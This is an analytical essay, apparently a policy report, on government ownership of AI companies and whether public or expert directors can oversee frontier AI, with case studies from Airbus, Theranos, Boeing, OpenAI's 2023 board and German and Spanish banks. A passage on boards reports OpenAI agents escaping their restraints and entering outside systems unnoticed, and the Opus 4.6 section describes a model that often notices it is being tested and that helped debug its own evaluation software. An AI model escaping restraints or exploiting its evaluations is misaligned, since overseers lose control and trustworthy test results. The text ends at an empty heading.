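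State ownership doesn't explain it very well either. The Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, Norway's main telephone company, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, yet both countries built fast networks early. Britain had sold all of BT by the 1990s but was still late in bringing fibre to homes. Deutsche Telekom's market position probably mattered more. Until the early 2000s, the company also owned most of Germany's cable television network, which in other countries competed with telephone lines for internet customers.

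A German law of 2007 is better evidence for R Street's side. It largely exempted new networks, such as the one Deutsche Telekom was building, from rules on opening them to competitors. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2009. The government held nearly a third of Deutsche Telekom, and the law is the kind of favour that critics expect when a government regulates a company it partly owns. However, the government might have done the same for a national champion in which it held no stake.

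The Airbus case is more mixed. In 2006 the A380, its giant passenger jet, fell more than two years behind schedule, at an initial cost of $7 billion to the parent company, EADS. R Street blames the political structure that the owner governments imposed, but the immediate cause was technical. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software, and much of the wiring made in Germany did not fit when it reached France. Politics contributed indirectly, because the partner countries had divided the work among themselves and the national sites had kept their own tools. A director who knew to ask whether the sites' designs were compatible might have exposed the problem sooner. Ignorance among the people running the company, rather than among ministers, therefore probably did some of the harm.

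Political interests then shaped the recovery. The French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs, and Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison". But the German government owned no EADS shares directly when the crisis began, and the main German stake belonged to the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The chancellor had influence because thousands of Germans built aircraft for Airbus, and a ban on state shareholding would not have removed that influence.

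Airbus has been a commercial success overall, and R Street grants that it produced competitive aircraft. It delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025, helped by Boeing's trouble with the 737 MAX. The A380 sold poorly, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021. State backing didn't prevent good engineering. But Airbus had decades to catch up with Boeing, and R Street's worry about speed could still be right for AI, where a lead can disappear in months.

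Renault is the clearest case of political interest. A 2014 French law gave double votes to shares that the same investor had held for at least two years, unless a company's shareholders voted by a two-thirds majority to opt out. Renault's board asked its shareholders to opt out in April 2015. Before the vote, the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake from 15 percent to almost 20 percent, and the board's proposal won about 60 percent, less than the two-thirds it needed. Macron knew what the purchase would do, and a minister with an engineering degree would have had the same reason to make it. Nissan, Renault's partner, objected to the state's new power, and the government agreed that December to limit its votes on most matters.

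R Street calls this the starkest version of the "golden share trap", but France used ordinary shares and a law that applied to every listed French company. It won at a shareholder meeting rather than in the boardroom, so barring the state from board seats would not have changed the outcome. A promise to vote with the board, like the one in the Intel deal, would have changed it.

### Interference or democratic control

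Supporters can accept much of this history and draw the opposite lesson, because they want public directors to pursue aims that private shareholders would not. For example, workers may strongly support a government decision to keep their steel plant open, even though investors see it as political interference. Todd Tucker, an advocate of public ownership quoted by the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, considers "greater democratic control" a bigger reason for the Sanders plan than the money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, accuse critics of overlooking the "civic dividends" of government stakes.

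The blog's author doubts that ownership would be democratic. In practice, a few government experts might decide complicated technical questions with little transparency. This objection gets stronger as the appointees become more expert, because fewer voters could follow their reasoning. A published record of how each representative voted, and why, would partly answer this objection, but the Sanders bill doesn't require one.

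In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, also suggests that some of the free-market objections are exaggerated. A government whose shares fall in value doesn't have to sell them, and a market dominated by a few huge companies isn't very free to begin with. Avi-Yonah also thinks an act of Congress would create less of a conflict of interest than deals the White House makes alone. This last reply is weaker. A statute would make the terms public and could add ethics rules, but the government would still profit from products it is supposed to judge.

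American experience should soon provide more evidence than three old European cases. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts 40 companies in which the US government now has stakes and describes those stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

Some of these objections disappear if the government owns shares but appoints no directors. OpenAI's proposal is the most prominent plan of this kind. According to Tom's Hardware, Sam Altman suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. He reportedly raised the idea with Trump, the Commerce Secretary and the Treasury Secretary.

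At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI set in March 2026, its 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, the most the Sanders bill would allow, each person would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's shares. Other companies' shares would add to this, and the value could grow, but the dividend would still be small for someone who might lose their job to the technology.

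The plan was far from agreed when it became public. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, which added that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* explains that Altman's proposal also depends on Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta giving up similar stakes. Some of the leading firms were surprised when Trump said in June that he had spoken to all the AI companies about a partnership, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

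If the government took no board seats, it could collect the money without needing anyone who understands safety evaluations, but the conflict of interest would remain. The White House was deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in that decision. The sum is small compared with the federal budget, but politicians enjoy a rising share price, and Trump has boasted that the Intel stake is worth more than $60 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

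Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse harmful developments, and a 5 percent stake without a seat would not allow that. Supporters of his bill could go further and object that the government would profit from a risky release but have no director to argue against it. This objection is weaker for a 5 percent stake than for a larger one, because an owner of half the company would gain ten times as much from the same release.

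### A tax paid in shares

According to Avi-Yonah, the Sanders bill is based on the work of law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, but their own proposal is milder. Large AI companies would pay a tax in stock to a publicly managed trust. The trust would receive every class of share in existing proportions, along with "limited governance powers". Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this to public pension funds, which own large amounts of company stock without running the companies. The trust's managers would need some judgement about AI because the trust would have a voice at shareholder meetings, but they would not approve training budgets.

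Avi-Yonah finds two weaknesses in the plan. AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the trust would have to sell shares to raise money, shrinking its holding each time. A government also can't behave like a pension fund, because voters may blame it if a company it partly owns causes serious harm.

Avi-Yonah argues that the best reason for the tax is its potential to regulate the companies, rather than the revenue it would raise. Limited votes can't regulate them, so the government should take a golden share with real powers over the companies. If that proves too weak, Avi-Yonah suggests regulating AI companies as public utilities, as American governments once did with railways and electricity. A golden share with a veto would not require a government representative on the board, but someone in government would still need enough technical knowledge to decide when to use it.

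In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. That distinction helps compare the plans here, which also differ in where they require technical knowledge.

| Plan | Public share of the gains | Power over company decisions | Who would need to understand AI |
|---|---|---|---|
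| Sanders bill | Half | Half the votes, and board seats | Commissioners and fund representatives |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5 percent | No details published | Hardly anyone, if the stake is passive |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax | Part of each company's stock | Limited votes | Managers of the trust |
| Avi-Yonah's golden share | None required | A veto or similar right | Officials who decide when to use it |
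| Regulation | None | Whatever powers Congress grants | The agency's staff |

### A regulator instead of a director

An agency can hire a biologist, a computer security specialist and a team that tests models, and have them examine every company. A fund would need representatives on every covered company's board, and few would be strong in all those fields. They would also rely on papers prepared by management, while an agency can run its own tests.

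An agency can also hold every company in a country to the same safety standard. If a public director persuades only one company to delay a dangerous model, a competitor may release a similar one the next month. The fund would have seats on every board, but representatives who tried to slow all the companies together could break the bill's ban on using the fund's votes to coordinate how companies compete. The American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce that ban when all the representatives have the same goals.

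The government also doesn't need shares to stop a release. Engadget reports that in 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later let the company restore it. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved. The government had no directors on either company's board.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes what a specialist agency would need. It proposes making CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent body with competitive pay, faster hiring and temporary posts for researchers from industry. Once the centre had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Companies would also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and protect employees who report safety problems.

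OpenAI has an obvious interest in how strict such an agency is, and its plan is lenient where it matters most, because the centre could recommend changes to a model but not block it. If the centre missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. Under the plan, federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's plan would let the government block dangerous deployments, which makes it a more serious alternative to public directors.

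Sanders and Schneier would combine regulation with a tax on data centres' energy use and publicly built AI models. Swiss public institutions have already built one, called Apertus, which does well on transparency and copyright but does not seriously compete with the best commercial models. Building public models could also help oversight, because engineers who had trained one would know a good deal about what to ask a company that trains bigger ones.

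Supporters of board seats can reply that a regulator usually sees a model too late. OpenAI partly concedes this in its plan, acknowledging that tests before release may not show the government how capabilities are developing. It recommends regular independent assessments that also cover powerful models used only inside a company. Assessors with that access could learn much of what a director learns and would probably understand more of it, though they could not vote on the budget or dismiss the chief executive.

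The other reply is that Congress may never create a strong regulator. A writer on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, who is often sceptical of regulation but wants a lot of it for AI, doubts that legislators can manage it yet and thinks it may take "a crisis or two". This is a fair criticism of relying on regulation, but it applies at least as much to the Sanders bill, which the same Congress would have to pass.

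### Disagreements that evidence could settle

How much political direction an AI company should have is largely a question of values. But the two sides also disagree about several matters of fact:

- **Whether knowledge changes a board's decisions.** If boards with technical experts oversee risk no better than other boards, qualifications matter less than either side assumes. Studies that compare similar companies could show this.
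- **Whether government-appointed directors follow the politicians who appoint them.** Their voting records would help, especially where a director's view of the company's interest conflicted with a minister's.
- **Whether a government is softer on companies it partly owns.** The test is to compare its treatment of them with its treatment of their competitors, before and after it bought the shares.
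- **Whether a passive stake stays passive.** Intel and the other recent American deals should show whether officials without seats still influence plant closures, contracts or appointments.
- **Whether an agency can hire and keep the specialists it needs.** CAISSI and its foreign counterparts have records of staffing, pay and completed tests.
- **Whether directors learn of dangers earlier than inspectors do.** Past corporate failures can show what reached the board, when it did, and whether an outside inspector already knew.
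- **Whether public ownership would drive away investment.** Companies' funding and borrowing costs after a government takes a stake would give some indication, though no government has taken half of a whole industry on the terms in the Sanders bill.

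## What an AI company's board decides and what knowledge that takes

How much a government-appointed director needs to know about AI depends on what the board decides. In many companies, executives can release a model without a board vote. But the board approves the rules they follow and the money they spend, and it can step in when something goes wrong. Five kinds of decision matter most to people outside the company.

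| Decision | What is technical | What is a judgement of value | What a director should be able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | What the model can do, and whether the tests would have found a danger | How much risk the public should bear for the benefits | Which of these tests could still have given us bad news? |
| Spending on computing power | How much capacity future models will need, and on which chips | How much of the company to stake on one forecast | What do we still owe if revenue is half what you expect? |
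| Securing model weights (the files that hold a trained model) | Who could copy the files, and whether staff would notice | How far to slow research in order to make theft harder | How many people and programs can read the weights today? |
| Responding to an incident | What happened, and whether it is still happening | Whom to tell, and whether to stop a service before the facts are clear | What would our logs have missed? |
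| Removing a chief executive | Whether the executive's reports about the technology were accurate | Whether lost trust justifies the disruption | Who runs the company tomorrow, and will the staff stay? |

Anthropic's directors are betting on how much computing power models will need years from now, because the company orders capacity well before it expects to use it. According to Zinner, Anthropic had commitments of roughly $900 billion when it went public, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic can pay because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale.

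A banker might also understand the financial side of the bet better than a machine-learning researcher would. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers it loans to pay for that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its shares. A director should know what each of these contracts allows Broadcom to do if sales disappoint. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its business plan centers on having AI systems build better AI systems. A director who approves the computing budget is therefore also approving that plan, which could create dangers inside the company long before anyone votes on a release.

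Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of protection. The strictest level, which should withstand the most capable governments, would make everyday research much slower. An engineer can tell the board what protection is feasible, but the board has to decide which attackers the company must keep out.

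A board may never hear of an incident, because management can't report what it hasn't noticed. Ammon News reported in *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems in a series of incidents without the company's researchers knowing. A director who asks only for a list of known incidents will therefore get a reassuring answer from a company with poor monitoring. The board may also have little time to find out more, since a California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

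### From test results to a vote

AI companies publish much of the evidence behind a release in a system card, a report on what they tested and what they found. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a good example because Anthropic is frank in it about the limits of the tests, although the company has released stronger models since. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received their reports. This example assumes instead that the decision went to directors who could delay the release.

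The directors would have started with the threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic had promised these for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, because such a model might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to check it. Setting the threshold there was partly a value judgement, and a director with no technical training could have argued for a lower one.

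The next item would have been the automated tests, in which the model attempts research tasks. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that Anthropic thought they no longer helped to rule the ability out. One task was to speed up a piece of software. With an experimental set of tools, the model made the software run 427 times faster, more than double the speedup it achieved in the standard set-up. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. A director who knew how engineers build such tests would have asked how far the model's other scores might rise with better tools.

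Because the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with improved tools. The sample was small enough that, if one in six of all the company's researchers had thought it could, a random sample of that size would still have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to sell the model.

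There was little outside evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. The model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test, Apollo thought its good behaviour would prove little without much more work. Anthropic's engineers had also used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a model with bad aims could exploit this arrangement.

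A manager could have truthfully summarized all this for the board by saying that no test had shown the model could do a researcher's job, that the staff surveyed were unanimous, and that the existing safeguards would stay in place. A director without technical knowledge would probably have found that reassuring, but one who had run evaluations would have noticed that the company had largely run out of useful tests and was relying on opinion.

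The vote would have become a value judgement only then. The directors could reasonably have approved the release, because the staff were probably right, or limited it to a few customers while engineers built harder tests. Delay would have put the company at a disadvantage, since OpenAI released a competing coding model on the same day. But directors who had heard only the manager's sentence could not have weighed the risk against that disadvantage, because nobody would have told them what the risk was.

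Non-specialists could ask some of the useful questions here. Anyone who has commissioned a survey would ask how many people answered it, and a good auditor would ask why the model had worked on its own evaluation. But only someone who knew that a model's score depends on the set-up around it would think to ask about tools.

### What Delaware law expects of a director

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law does not require directors to understand what their company makes. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts'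 competence. A director who read only management's summary of the Opus 4.6 tests could therefore have voted for release with little fear of a lawsuit.

Directors' ability to rely on reports from others has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, had approved its sale after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not studied the terms himself. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this talk was not a report they could rely on. Delaware has since let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

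Directors also have a legal duty to monitor the company. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge held that they must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Shareholders who sue have to show that the directors made no such effort, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge thought this might be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law, and for two decades most of these suits failed early.

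*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers' warnings never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that factory inspections were not board monitoring, and that the board had to make a real effort to oversee a risk so central to the company. By the same reasoning, an AI company's board could not substitute the Commerce Department's tests of the company's models for its own oversight.

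A court would probably consider dangerous model behaviour as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. A claim against their directors could still be weaker than the one against Blue Bell's, because Delaware judges are much more willing to fault directors when a company breaks the law than when it misjudges a business risk. Food makers have to follow detailed safety rules, while many of the AI industry's safety practices are still voluntary, though laws like California's make some of them mandatory.

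None of this ensures that directors understand what they read. The duty requires a board to set up a way for bad news to reach it and to respond to that news. A board could meet the first requirement with a quarterly safety report that none of its members could follow.

### Eminence at Theranos and Boeing

A government looking for public directors could find plenty of retired ministers, judges and generals, and experienced people often do well in fields they never studied. Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, had a board with similar backgrounds. It included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, and James Mattis, a retired general who later became defence secretary. Two other directors had trained as doctors, but no one on the board specialised in laboratory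 testing.

Theranos's own device could do only about a dozen kinds of test, and staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. A specialist would have asked how many tests ran on the device and how its results compared with an ordinary laboratory's. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, warned him in 2014 that the technology was unreliable, but Shultz believed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive. Mattis later testified at Holmes's trial that he had relied on her for what he knew about the technology. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

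Expert directors might not have saved Theranos, because Holmes held almost all the votes and could have replaced them, but they could have resigned and explained why. The statesmen on the board were intelligent, and Perry had a doctorate in mathematics. But they had no independent way to tell whether the blood test worked or had only been described convincingly, and their fame helped reassure investors who couldn't tell either.

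Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes is a more complicated case. It included public figures such as a former White House chief of staff, a former US trade representative and Caroline Kennedy, a former ambassador. But the chief executive was an aerospace engineer, and other directors had run an airline and General Electric's aircraft-engine business. Several directors could have understood the fault that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor got a false reading and repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

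Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in *In re Boeing* (2021) a Delaware court let the main claim go ahead. At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' account, which drew on the board's own papers. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that management was not required to report to them on it. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors largely accepted the chief executive's assurances and treated the disaster as a publicity problem. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

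Theranos's directors did not know enough to doubt what they were told. Some of Boeing's directors had the knowledge, but no regular process brought safety issues to them. Fixing both problems does not guarantee safety. Boeing set up a board safety committee in 2019 and recruited more engineers, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it.

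### OpenAI's expert board in November 2023

Few boards have known more about their company's product than OpenAI's did when it dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the world's most cited AI researchers, and Greg Brockman had built much of the company's engineering. Adam D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, Tasha McCauley had worked in robotics, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman, who held the sixth seat.

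The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, a reason that had little to do with engineering. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. If Toner is right, even directors who could understand every test result depended on management to tell them which tests existed.

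The directors then handled Altman's dismissal badly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that, according to Brockman, Mira Murati was the only member of management who knew of the decision in advance. She became interim chief executive, and Emmett Shear replaced her two days later. The next day, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman.

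Many of the signatories were not neutral judges of the directors' competence, because they owned shares that they expected to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. But the directors made it easy to side against them by giving staff no example of what Altman had done. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter three days later.

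The directors needed evidence they could publish, a successor the staff would accept, and some idea of what Microsoft would do. Another AI researcher on the board would not have helped much, but a former cabinet secretary or bank chief who had removed powerful people before would probably have thought of all three. Public directors would need this kind of experience too, because no board can enforce its decisions if the company's staff can leave.

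### OpenAI's directors and its safety committee

OpenAI has since added more directors who have run large institutions. Bret Taylor, the chair, is a software engineer who became co-chief executive of Salesforce. Paul Nakasone used to lead the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he should know a great deal about protecting model weights from foreign spies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, are well placed to question the computing contracts and the planned stock market listing.

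Zico Kolter is the best qualified person on AI safety. He heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on the safety and robustness of AI systems (OpenAI, 2024). In 2023 he and several colleagues published an automatic method for writing prompts that defeat chatbots' safeguards, work that prepared him well to judge a company's claim that its safeguards work. But he and Paul Christiano are only observers on the company's board.

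Their influence comes through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Its responsibilities cover safety and security practices across OpenAI, not only new products. In 2025, OpenAI committed to California's attorney general that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations, Fortune (2025) reported.

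A committee like this deals with the problem in the Opus 4.6 example better than one expert among nine directors could, because the other directors can outvote a single expert, but a committee that follows the evidence can delay the release. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

OpenAI's committee has weaknesses, though. It gets its briefings from the managers it oversees, much as the 2023 board did. When OpenAI restructured, all of the committee's members except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them had a legal duty to the business whose products they could delay. Outsiders can't tell how strict the committee is, because Kolter declined in a 2025 interview to say whether it had ever held back a model, citing confidentiality. The agents' break-ins happened while the committee was in place, which suggests that its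 power over releases left other dangers uncovered, though it doesn't prove that the committee was negligent.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's most technical director is its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. His research background makes him well informed, but as chief executive he is also the person whose judgement the board most needs to check. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. In early October 2026 the other directors were Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital, and three people the Trust had elected: Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

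Hastings co-founded Netflix and studied computer science. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors before he went to the White House, where he helped oversee technology and regulatory policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Narasimhan is a doctor who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, Anthropic says. He may be the most useful of the three for a release decision, because a drug company also has to decide whether limited trials justify selling a product to millions of people. Someone who has done that for years would almost certainly question a survey of 16 employees. Unlike a drug, though, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

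Jay Kreps, a software engineer whom the Trust had also elected, stepped down in May, and his seat was still vacant in October. loops points out that Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. With three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, he could therefore have decided a tied vote, even though the Trust is entitled to elect a majority. A public body that was slow to fill its seats would lose influence in the same way.

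Critics of the Trust mostly say that its trustees know too little about AI. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Richard Fontaine, who advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, covers national security. Ben Bernanke covers economic policy, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers social enterprise. The trustee with expertise in AI safety was Christiano, one of the first trustees, who left in 2024 to work for the government's testing centre.

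Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wrote that the Trust seemed well equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption but less so with the danger of losing control of AI. Kingston noted in its favour that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but he would still need help to judge whether a particular test had ruled it out.

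Christopher Stubbs's background partly answers the criticism. He has spent his career measuring faint signals with complicated instruments, and was the first project scientist for what is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile. According to Kahn, Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model answers the same question differently each time. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A physicist with this background could probably learn to question a safety evaluation in months.

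Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who co-led the state's working group on frontier AI, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee or public director who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrels with its executives.

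Public directors would join these people, so it is fair to compare them with the current directors rather than with a board of AI researchers. A fund representative with several years' experience testing frontier models would probably know more about safety evaluations than anyone with a vote on OpenAI's board, and more than any Anthropic director except Dario Amodei. A former senator with no technical background would know about as much about AI as some of the current directors, but would be less useful than Vince when the board considered a loan from a chip supplier, or than Nakasone when it dealt with stolen model weights.

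## Studies of political appointees and expert directors

There are too few frontier AI companies to compare those with government-appointed directors and those without. Banks are the nearest substitute. In the 2000s several governments controlled large banks that competed with private ones, and the financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed which banks had taken too much risk.

### Ministers on German bank boards

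In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's executives. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied these boards at the country's 29 largest banks. They classed 13 of the banks as state-owned and 16 as private. They scored 593 board members on 14 yes-or-no questions about their careers. Three questions were about degrees in business or economics, six about experience in banking and financial markets, and five about management. The table covers the members who represented the banks' owners in January 2008.

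| Background | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Degree in business or economics | 27% | 20% |
| Had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Politician or senior official | 6% | 48% |

Hau and Thum could calculate crisis losses for 25 of the banks. The state-owned ones lost 2.3 to 3.3 times as much as private banks of the same size, depending on the method of adjustment. IKB, which lost a tenth of its assets, was hard to classify as state-owned because the state development bank owned only 38 percent of it when the trouble began. Without IKB, the state-owned banks' average loss falls from 1.7 to 0.9 percent of assets, which is still about twice the private banks' 0.4 percent.

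Banks whose boards had more financial experience had smaller losses. Hau and Thum estimate that a bank whose board scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) had losses 46 percent smaller relative to its assets. That figure is an approximation based on logarithms, and the exact conversion is about 37 percent. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses. This is the most useful result for anyone choosing AI directors, because it suggests that a good degree and a management career are poor substitutes for having worked with the product. But 25 banks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from either.

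Causation could also run the other way. A chief executive who plans to take large risks may prefer board members who won't ask about them. Troubled companies may also attract a particular kind of director, such as someone the owners bring in to rescue the company. Hau and Thum addressed this by examining only the inexperience that state ownership and the number of political appointees could explain, since executives controlled neither. That part of the inexperience was also associated with higher losses.

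This makes executive recklessness a less likely explanation, but the method works only if politicians and state ownership affect losses solely through inexperience. Hau and Thum reply that political aims should have pushed the banks towards local borrowers, and that no German voter gained from American mortgage securities. That is a good argument against one kind of political pressure, but it doesn't address other ways state-owned banks differed, such as the weak core business that may have led some of them to seek riskier profits.

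Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to oversee the bank's managers. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the scoring for the 17 banks from the original group that still operated separately. Most boards had improved slightly by 2023, but the public banks remained far behind the private ones in financial and management experience. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010. The word "qualified" in the Sanders bill is even vaguer than the German standard.

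### Spanish savings bank chairmen

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Local and regional governments, founders, depositors and employees shared the board seats, and politicians often filled seats meant for the other groups. In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, Cuñat and Garicano (2010) compared 29 to 43 of these banks, depending on the data for each test. They studied the boards separately from the chairmen, who had executive power. Where a bank had changed chairman since 2001, they averaged the chairmen's backgrounds, weighted by time in office.

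In July 2009, borrowers were behind on about 4 percent of the average caja's loans. Cuñat and Garicano tested three features of the chairmen together, with an adjustment for the bank's size:

- **No postgraduate education** went with 0.96 percentage points more bad loans.
- **No banking experience** went with 1.24 points more.
- **Past public office** went with 0.82 points more.

A chairman with all three would raise a typical caja's share of bad loans from about 4 percent to about 7 percent. The result for public office is the weakest. It is significant only at a lenient threshold, and when Cuñat and Garicano tested public office alone, the effect shrank by almost half and could easily have been due to chance. Cajas chaired by a former politician had also earned slightly higher returns in 2006, before the crash, but had not lent more to property developers than the others. The higher returns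 are consistent with risky lending that later failed, but the similar lending to developers is evidence against that explanation.

Across whole boards, the share of seats that governments filled had no clear link with a caja's lending or its bad loans. Three Basque cajas had some of the most political boards in Spain and some of the most cautious loan books. Once Cuñat and Garicano allowed for whatever was special about those three, cajas with more politicians on their boards had more bad loans. A caja with a board made up entirely of politicians would have had a bad-loan rate about 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher than one with no politicians on its board.

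The null result may mean that politicians on boards do little harm. It may also mean that the boards had so little power over the chairmen that it hardly mattered who sat on them. Cuñat and Garicano consider this second possibility, which would count against both supporters and critics of public directors.

This study also has a small sample. It leaves out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which reported 17.3 percent bad loans after the Bank of Spain took it over and applied different accounting. If the bank is included, the result for postgraduate education is no longer significant. July 2009 was also too early to capture all the losses, because Spanish property loans kept going bad for years. Most of the cajas later merged, failed or became ordinary banks.

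Cuñat and Garicano concluded that the cajas needed professional leaders more than they needed fewer politicians. Their best example is Unicaja, the soundest of the four large cajas in Andalusia, whose chairman was both an economist with a doctorate and a former deputy minister in the regional government. They proposed splitting the top job in two. Someone who understood banking would run the caja, and a representative of society, who need not be an expert, would decide how to spend the profits. An AI company could not divide a vote on releasing a model as cleanly between an expert and a representative of society.

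### When experts made things worse

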